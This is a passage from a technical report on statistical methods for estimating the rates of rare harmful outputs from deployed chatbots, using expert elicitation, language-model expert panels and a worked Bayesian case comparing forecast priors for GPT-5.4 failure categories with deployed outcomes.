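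In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) had 76 participants in eight groups forecast 14 quantities concerning the Great Barrier Reef. A group's pooled estimate was almost always more accurate than its individual members' estimates, and discussion improved the estimates further. Neither study included anything like a failure that occurs in 1 of every 2,000 chatbot replies.

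The closest AI studies have no true answers to score experts against. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) used IDEA to convert results on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, into a real-world probability. They told experts that a criminal group has a 25% chance of creating working malware without AI, then asked how high the chance would be with a model that could solve a given exercise but nothing harder. The workshop lasted two hours, with 15 minutes per exercise. Of 20 people invited, seven answered every question, and the team excluded two of those seven for misreading the question.

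The experts worked in two separate groups. The table gives each group's average after discussion, calculated from the individual estimates.

| Hardest exercise the model can solve (fastest human team's time) | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun (7 minutes) | 28% | 27% |
| Network Tools (42 minutes) | 42% | 28% |
| Unbreakable (2 hours 3 minutes) | 39% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail (4 hours 4 minutes) | 58% | 33% |
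| Frog WAF (5 hours 30 minutes) | 72% | 38% |

On the last exercise, everyone in Group A said 70% or 75% and everyone in Group B said 38%. No participant gave a number close to the overall average of 58%. If the team had run only one group, it would have reported a consensus around either 72% or 38%. Group A reasoned that many criminals lack technical skill, so a capable model would help them a lot. Group B thought that results on isolated puzzles are weak evidence about the messy work of making real malware. The groups disagreed about how far test results carry over to real use, which is what a conversion factor has to express.

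Discussion did seem to clear up at least one misunderstanding. On the easiest exercise, one expert lowered their estimate from 75% to 30% after talking to the others. Participants also asked how strong the target's defenses were and whether the model could solve the exercise once or consistently. Several had been answering with different assumptions. Before asking for any numbers, a developer should settle such details, including which grader will count the failures and during which weeks.

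In SaferAI's larger follow-up study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each made two rounds of 50 estimates for one ransomware scenario, covering ten risk factors at five levels of AI capability. Between rounds they discussed their answers with superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. To save time, the team didn't ask about steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI. Even so, such a study takes each expert weeks or months of part-time work.

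The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One reason may be that a probability can't exceed 100%, which leaves less room to disagree. A rare failure rate is also a probability, but estimates of it can differ a hundredfold without coming near 100%, so a developer should expect experts to disagree widely about it.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average. The correlation ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts were about as confident when they disagreed with the group as when they agreed with it. This makes their stated ranges hard to trust, though it doesn't prove they were wrong. The team recommends against using the study's exact figures for decisions.

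SaferAI ran one small test with known answers. It asked a cybersecurity expert to review 12 probability estimates, three of which it had falsified along with their justifications. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging evidence that one expert could spot planted errors, but producing good estimates is harder.

### Language models as panelists

Recruiting nine experts out of 43 is hard, so several researchers have tried using language models instead. The results are good for some purposes, but not for setting the width of a prior.

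Lorenz and Fritz ran panels of five simulated experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, on five models. For three hacking benchmarks, they hid one AI agent's success rate and asked the panel to estimate it from the other agents' rates and descriptions of the agents and tasks. The table compares GPT-5.1's average error with the error from using the other agents' average rate as the estimate.

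| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 panel, percentage points | Average of the other agents, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 5.7 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 4.5 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 5.6 | 16.7 |

These are good results, but the panels had a table of nearly everything except the missing number. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the estimates for Cybench and CyberGym became negatively correlated with the true values. The largest calibration error on CyberGym was for an agent that outperformed every agent the panel had seen, and estimates for a new release often require the same kind of extrapolation. An average error of five percentage points, though small for a benchmark, is also very large for a deployed failure rate. If a failure occurs in 0.06% of turns, an estimate of 5% would be about 80 times too high.

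The panelists' ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as confidence intervals. The panel's disagreement is not a good substitute either, because five personas on one model are closer to one expert than to five. In Lorenz and Fritz's rerun of the SaferAI ransomware study, different personas on the same model initially differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, but by only 0.5 after they saw a summary of one another's views. The same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points before seeing the summary and 4.4 after.

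An earlier experiment has the same weakness. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) reports putting 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to 50 simulated experts, all running on GPT-4o mini. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters. But calibration is a weak test on its own, since a forecaster who answers every question with the overall share of "yes" outcomes is perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

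Barrett and colleagues then used the panel to estimate the chances of various flaws in a safety argument. For example, the panel estimated a 66% chance that evaluators under pressure would bias their tasks. The standard deviations across the panel were only 4 to 7 points, partly because the procedure stops once the standard deviation falls below 10.

Comparisons with human panels are mixed. On the malware question, GPT-5.1 differed from Group A by 5 points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by almost 17. In SaferAI's comparison, simulated experts running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave probabilities within 6% of the humans' on average, but quantities up to 70% lower. When the team multiplied the factors together, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a study of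 how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 under high warming, their panels' median was about 65 millimeters, and the human experts' was 120.

The most useful result for a developer is that simulated panels can reveal confusing questions. In the ransomware study, the panels gave oddly low estimates for ransom payments. The briefing listed both the share of victims who pay and the average amount paid, and the written reasoning showed that four of the five panelists on each model had multiplied the two, though the question was only about the amount. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the human median. Testing a questionnaire on a language model first costs very little and could save a human panel from similar confusion.

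Because models are easy to rerun, a developer can also check which evidence an estimate depends on. When Lorenz and Fritz added newer observations to the sea-level briefing, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%. A developer could remove the red-team results from a briefing and measure how much the forecast changes. Newer models may well give better estimates than these, but a developer should score them on its own past releases before giving their estimates any weight.

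### Overconfidence

People's ranges are also usually too narrow. In the MYPAN meeting, the specialists' agreed opinion about how the two drugs compared was equivalent to data from 39 patients on each drug, although nobody had ever run a trial of any treatment in children with the disease. That is almost twice the size of the trial they were planning, so the trial's results could hardly have changed their minds. The organizers calculated that if the true remission rates were 60% on the newer drug and 70% on the standard drug, the trial would still have a 29% chance of ending in a recommendation of the newer drug as about as good.

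Hampson and colleagues showed the specialists how many patients' data their opinion was equivalent to, and the group used this to moderate its confidence. A developer can similarly express the weight of a prior as a number of observed failures. An engineer who is 90% sure of a rate to within a factor of 1.5 is claiming to know as much as someone who has already observed 16 failures. Many people would widen their range if they were told this. Hampson and colleagues also showed how the prior would change after various hypothetical trial results, which is another good way to check whether a prior reflects what people believe.

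If an expert has a track record, the analyst can use it to correct the expert's ranges. Suppose the expert's 90% ranges have contained the truth only 60% of the time. In a normal distribution, 90% of the probability lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the center, and 60% lies within 0.84. The analyst should therefore widen the range on the log scale by a factor of 1.645/0.84, or about 2, so a range of a factor of 3 either way becomes a factor of almost 9. If the record covers only ten questions, this correction is very uncertain, but applying it is better than assuming that the expert has improved.

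### Anchoring on the test rate

People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay too close to it, even when they know it isn't the answer. This is a serious problem when the number is a test failure rate. An expert who divides the red team's 21% by 10 may think they have corrected it a lot, but 2.1% is still 33 times GPT-5.4's deployed harassment rate.

Asking for the number of flagged turns before anyone sees the test result helps keep experts from anchoring on it. So does starting from a different figure, such as another chatbot's deployed rate. Asking for the extremes before the best guess also reduces anchoring. Hampson and colleagues avoided questions like "What is the chance that the rate is between these two values?" because the values could become anchors. Question order can also affect estimates, and some participants in the malware workshop felt pushed to raise theirs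 with each exercise because the exercises got steadily harder.

### Developers judging their own product

The people who know a product's traffic, filters and graders best usually work for the company that wants to release it. They may underestimate failures because they want to ship, or because they designed the safeguards and struggle to imagine them failing. Barrett and colleagues consider such blind spots inevitable and recommend outside reviewers whose job is to find flaws in the developer's reasoning.

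Outsiders know little about what users type, so a developer can give them a sample of anonymized traffic and the test and deployed failure rates from older releases. The developer should hold back some of those rates as seed questions and score employees and outsiders on the same questions.

Publishing the two groups' estimates separately before pooling them is also useful. If employees expect 10 failures per 100,000 turns and outsiders expect 250, decision-makers should know that the pooled median of 50 depends on how many people the company invited from each group. With four employees and one outsider, each as confident as the optimist and pessimist above, averaging probabilities gives a median of about 13 and reduces the chance of more than 500 failures from 10% to 4%. Giving each group half the total weight, whatever its size, removes the temptation to fill the panel with colleagues.

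## A worked case: priors for GPT-5.4 checked against what happened

This section sets priors for GPT-5.4 using only its Challenging Prompts scores, its simulated failure rates and the deployed failure rates of earlier models. These data all existed on April 20, 2026, the day before Williams and colleagues looked at GPT-5.4's outcomes, although OpenAI didn't publish many of the figures until June. The priors are new reconstructions, and OpenAI didn't use this procedure. Because the outcomes are now known, the section applies the same rules to every category and gives alternatives where a different choice was possible.

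### Harassment

GPT-5.4 failed 21.0% of the challenging harassment prompts. Multiplying that by the average conversion factor from the three earlier models gives 44 failures per 100,000 turns. Simulation gave 36.5, and GPT-5.2's deployed rate was 56.0.

The simulated harassment rate should be corrected upward because simulation underestimated the rate for two earlier models. It predicted 38.6 for GPT-5.1, whose deployed rate was 70.4, and 29.2 for GPT-5.2, whose deployed rate was 56.0. The deployed rates were on average 1.87 times the simulated ones, and multiplying the new forecast by that factor would raise it to 68.

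The other categories suggest that the two errors behind that correction are similar only by luck. For self-harm, simulation was slightly too high for GPT-5.1 (6.2 forecast, 5.5 observed) and then almost four times too low for GPT-5.2 (1.3 forecast, 5.0 observed). Across the nine harmful-content categories, a category's error for one release did little to predict its error for the next, so using one correction for all nine is safer. The 18 earlier forecasts were too low by a factor of 1.38 on average, and applying that factor raises the harassment forecast to 50.

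The three forecasts are now 44, 50 and 56, and averaging their logarithms gives a center of 50. To set the width, the analyst needs to know how far each kind of forecast had missed before:

- The converted test rate has a transfer spread of 0.75.
- The corrected simulation has a spread of 0.61.
- The previous model's rate also has a spread of 0.61, leaving out extremism, where the counts were tiny.

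When GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 came out, simulation tended to be too low in the same categories as the previous model's rate, and the correlation between their errors was about 0.5. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) shows that correlated forecasts add less than independent ones. If the errors of every pair of forecasts have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the three reduces the spread to 0.54, compared with 0.38 if the errors were independent.

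Even 0.54 is optimistic, because the correlation was estimated from only two model changes. The reconstruction therefore uses 0.63, which assumes that combining forecasts doesn't reduce the error. This gives the prior as much weight as 2.5 observed failures. With a lognormal distribution, the 90% range is 18 to 141 failures per 100,000 turns.

The deployed rate was 63.4, about 27% above the center. Using 68 for the simulation would have given a center of 55, slightly closer to the outcome, and a range of 20 to 156.

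### Non-violent wrongdoing

GPT-5.4 passed every test prompt about non-violent wrongdoing. Adding half a failure and applying the average conversion factor gives a forecast of 0.3 per 100,000 turns. The corrected simulation gives 16.5, and GPT-5.2's rate was 13.2.

Averaging all three as before gives a center of 4.1 and a 90% range of 1.4 to 11.5, which barely includes the deployed rate of 11.4. But half a failure is very weak evidence, with a log-scale counting error of about 2.2. Weighting each forecast by its precision would give the test about 3% of the total weight. Leaving the test out gives a center of 14.8 and a range of 5.2 to 42, which fits the outcome much better.

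That choice did not require hindsight, because the size of the counting error was known before anyone saw the outcome. The conflict between the forecasts was also known by then, since the simulated rate was about six times the converted upper bound from the test. An analyst who noticed this conflict could have asked OpenAI to rerun the older models on the current prompts. The revised scores that point to a change in the test appeared in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card on April 23, two days after the team looked at the outcomes.

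### Calculator hacking

Challenging Prompts doesn't cover calculator hacking, so the analyst has only a simulated rate of 1.7 per 100,000 turns and GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0. The 1.38 correction comes from harmful content and may not apply here. Without it, the prior is centered at 4.3, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 12.

The deployed rate was 35.2, about eight times the prior's center. Under the prior, the probability of a rate at least that high was about 1 in 2,200.

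The disagreement between the two forecasts was a warning sign before release. If each forecast has a spread of 0.63 and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the forecasts should differ by a factor of 6.5 or more only about once in 300 cases. Averaging their logarithms hides that disagreement. Averaging their probabilities, as an analyst might do with two experts' forecasts, widens the 90% range to about 0.8 to 25 and raises the probability of 35.2 or more to 1.6%. The outcome is still outside the range because both forecasts were too low.

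### Full weight, discounting and a robust mixture

A developer that trusted its data completely would have ended up with much narrower priors. The table compares three approaches:

- The full-weight prior counts about 200,000 simulated turns and 200,000 real GPT-5.2 turns as if they were all GPT-5.4's own.
- The discounted prior is the reconstruction above, worth 2.5 failures.
- The robust mixture gives the discounted prior an 80% share, and the other 20% to a curve with the same center and a spread of 2.

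| Failure | Full weight, 90% range | Discounted, 90% range | Robust mixture, 90% range | Deployed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 41 to 52 | 18 to 141 | 11 to 232 | 63.4 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 9.8 to 15.7 | 5.2 to 42 | 3.2 to 69 | 11.4 |
| Calculator hacking | 4.4 to 8.6 | 1.5 to 12 | 0.9 to 20 | 35.2 |

(All rates are per 100,000 turns.)

The full-weight prior did best on non-violent wrongdoing, where its narrow range contained the outcome. For harassment, its center of 46 was reasonable, but the outcome fell outside its range because 185 failures from other sources had made that range far too narrow.

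None of the three ranges includes the rate of calculator hacking, but the mixture assigned a 3% probability to a rate of 35.2 or more, about 65 times what the discounted prior assigned. Its estimate also corrects faster once graders find failures at about the deployed rate, as the next table shows.

| Graded turns | Failures found | Full weight | Discounted | Robust mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
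| 20,000 | 7 | 7.7 | 18 | 28 |
| 100,000 | 35 | 12 | 30 | 34 |

After 100,000 turns, the full-weight estimate is still a third of the true rate. A developer relying on it would believe calculator hacking was about as common as in GPT-5.2, even though it had tripled.

### Coverage across the nine harmful-content categories

A prior can do well on one category by luck, so it is more useful to check how often its ranges contain the outcome across categories. This table applies the same rules to every harmful-content category in Challenging Prompts. Two categories have no test forecast because GPT-5.4 passed every prompt.

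| Failure | Converted test | Corrected simulation | Previous rate | Center | 90% range | Deployed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 89 | 127 | 88.7 | 100 | 35 to 283 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 44 | 50 | 56.0 | 50 | 18 to 141 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 15 | 35 | 17.8 | 21 | 7.4 to 59 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 30 | 22 | 24.9 | 25 | 9.0 to 72 | 15.9 |
| Violence | 16 | 16 | 11.4 | 14 | 5.0 to 40 | 13.7 |
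| Sexual content involving minors | 9.7 | 11 | 7.2 | 9.1 | 3.2 to 26 | 12.3 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | none | 17 | 13.2 | 15 | 5.2 to 42 | 11.4 |
| Self-harm | 1.3 | 7.6 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 1.3 to 10 | 3.7 |
| Extremism | none | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.4 | 4.6 |

Eight of the nine deployed rates fall inside their 90% ranges, about as many as expected. The full-weight priors cover only three of the nine (violence, non-violent wrongdoing and self-harm), while the robust mixtures cover all nine.

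Eight out of nine is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the ranges covered only 70% of outcomes, they would still capture at least eight of nine about one time in five, even if the categories were independent. The categories aren't independent, because all nine outcomes come from the same release.

The miss on extremism was partly predictable. GPT-5.2's rate of 0.8 per 100,000 comes from only one or two failures, and the simulated rate from two or three. Adding the counting error from such small counts to the spread would have raised the upper limit from 3.4 to about 4.5, still just below the outcome. The rate had also risen 18-fold from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, so an analyst had good reason to use a wider prior for extremism than for the other categories.

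For the other 11 failures in the study, including calculator hacking, an analyst would have had only the uncorrected simulation and the previous rate. A prior that averages their logarithms and uses the same spread covers 10 of the 11, for a total of 18 of 20. On April 20, the registered forecasts still contained a mistaken figure of 74 for GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, and using it would have lowered the total to 17.

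Combining the forecasts did little to improve the centers. Across the eight categories other than extremism, the typical error was a factor of 1.38 for the combined center, 1.39 for the corrected simulation alone and 1.50 for the previous rate. The main benefit was seeing when the forecasts disagreed.

An analyst working before the release would have had different simulated rates. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 card, dated March 5, 2026, implies 46.6 harassment failures per 100,000 turns, compared with 36.5 in the April rerun. For sexual content, it implies 47.1, about half the later forecast of 92.1. The uncorrected March figures still cover eight of the nine categories, so the result doesn't depend on the later improvements to the simulation.

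The March card also shows that an analyst would usually have made the forecasts worse by lowering them to allow for the product's extra safeguards. OpenAI expected those safeguards to keep violations below its forecasts, but the deployed rates were higher in 10 of the 11 harmful-content categories in the card. This doesn't mean the safeguards failed, since changes in traffic and flaws in the simulation also affected the comparison.

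### How long the prior matters

Deployment data carry as much weight as a prior equivalent to 2.5 failures once graders have found 2.5 failures. The table shows how long that takes if a developer grades 1,000 random turns a day with a perfect grader.

| Failure | Rate | Turns needed for 2.5 failures | Time at 1,000 turns a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 63.4 per 100,000 | 4,000 | 4 days |
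| Calculator hacking | 35.2 per 100,000 | 7,100 | 1 week |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 per 100,000 | 22,000 | 3 weeks |
| Extremism | 4.6 per 100,000 | 54,000 | 8 weeks |
| A one-in-ten-million failure | 0.01 per 100,000 | 25 million | 68 years |

For harassment, the prior mainly affects the release decision and the first few days after release. A weak prior does little lasting damage even if it is poor. The full-weight harassment prior, however, counts as much as 185 observed failures, so matching it would take about 290,000 turns, or nearly ten months at the same pace.

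If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, the developer may never learn much about its rate beyond the prior. OpenAI's sample of about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations would have had only a 7% chance of containing even one such failure. OpenAI's simulation can't provide a central estimate for the prior either, because OpenAI gives its limit as one in 200,000, and this failure is far rarer.

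Grading every turn automatically would help less than it seems. A day's 100 million turns would contain ten such failures, but a grader that wrongly flags one good reply in 100,000 would also produce 1,000 false flags. Oversampling the riskier conversations and correcting for it, as Williams and colleagues suggest, works only if the developer has some idea of which conversations are risky. Failures that depend on a new tool may not appear in old conversations.

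### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer can judge whether a prior is sensible more easily from simulated failure counts than from "lognormal, median 50, spread 0.63" alone. In a *prior predictive check*, the analyst draws a failure rate from the prior, simulates the number of failures in a sample of a given size, and repeats this thousands of times. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) points out that the check uses simulations instead of observed data, so analysts can use it to improve a model without using the data twice. For harassment, the middle 90% of simulated counts would be roughly as follows:

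| Prior | Failures in 20,000 turns | Failures in 700,000 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 4 to 15 | 275 to 375 |
| Discounted | 2 to 30 | 120 to 990 |
| Robust mixture | 1 to 48 | 75 to 1,600 |
| Expected count at the deployed rate | 13 | 444 |

The smaller sample would not have exposed the full-weight prior's overconfidence, because the error would have been too small to distinguish from chance variation. The reviewer should therefore ask for simulations that use the same sample size the developer will use to score the forecast.

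*Toward a principled Bayesian workflow in cognitive science* (2019) recommends deciding which results would be extreme before running the simulations. A reviewer might set the threshold at 500 failures per 100,000 turns, since the highest harmful-content rate in the earlier models was 88.7. The probability of a rate above 500 is about 1 in 7,500 under the discounted prior and 1 in 40 under the mixture. Neither figure is obviously right, but *Visualization in Bayesian workflow* (2017) advises that simulated data should include at least some extreme but plausible results. After an 18-fold jump in the extremism rate, a forecast that was off by a factor of ten was plausible, which favors the mixture.

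The reviewer should also ask for a *sensitivity analysis*, which shows how the conclusion changes under other reasonable assumptions. Suppose the developer will release the model only if the chance of more than 100 harassment failures per 100,000 turns is below 10%. In the table, the center stays at 50 and the spread varies.

| Spread | Worth in failures | 90% range | Chance of more than 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
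| 0.2 | 25 | 36 to 69 | 0.02% |
| 0.4 | 6.3 | 26 to 96 | 4% |
| 0.63 | 2.5 | 18 to 141 | 14% |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 13 to 186 | 19% |
| 1.17 | 0.7 | 7 to 341 | 28% |

The model passes with a spread of 0.4 and fails with 0.63, so the developer would have to defend its choice of spread. The choice of evidence matters much less for harassment, where leaving out any one of the three forecasts moves the center only to between 47 and 53. For calculator hacking, leaving out one of the two forecasts moves the center to either 1.7 or 11.0, and a reviewer who saw that would know not to trust the average.

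Before launch, the developer should put the whole forecast in a dated record that it can't quietly edit. The record should contain each failure's definition, the grader's exact instructions, the source of every input, the spread, the mixture shares and the scoring rule. It should also fix the period for measuring the outcome, as Williams and colleagues did when they registered a window from 7 to 21 days after release. Someone outside the team should check the inputs against their sources. That check might have caught the mistaken rate for fabricated facts before anyone saw the results.

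A written record isn't enough to compare forecasts with outcomes if the developer later changes its tools, as happened with the GPT-5.5 forecasts. The developer should also keep the old grader and, where its privacy rules allow, a sample of the graded replies. OpenAI says it will prioritize making such comparisons possible for future system cards.

After release, the developer should publish a score for every forecast. A common choice is the log of the probability density the prior gave to the observed rate, summed over all the failures. Under this score, a narrow prior does well if it is right and very badly if it is wrong.

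Across the nine harmful-content categories, the discounted prior gives the observed outcomes about 2.3 times the joint density that the robust mixture does. The mixture does slightly worse on eight categories because it spreads its probability more widely, and it does better only on extremism. Adding calculator hacking puts the mixture ahead by a factor of about 4, but that category was picked because it was the worst miss in the study, so adding it alone is unfair to the discounted prior. Over all 20 failures, the mixture leads by a factor of only 1.4, which is close to a draw.

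Across the 20 failures, the typical error of the combined center was 0.72 on the log scale, and calculator hacking accounts for about 40% of the squared error. An analyst using the same method for the next release should therefore widen the prior's spread from 0.63 to about 0.7, which would give the prior the same weight as about two observed failures instead of 2.5.
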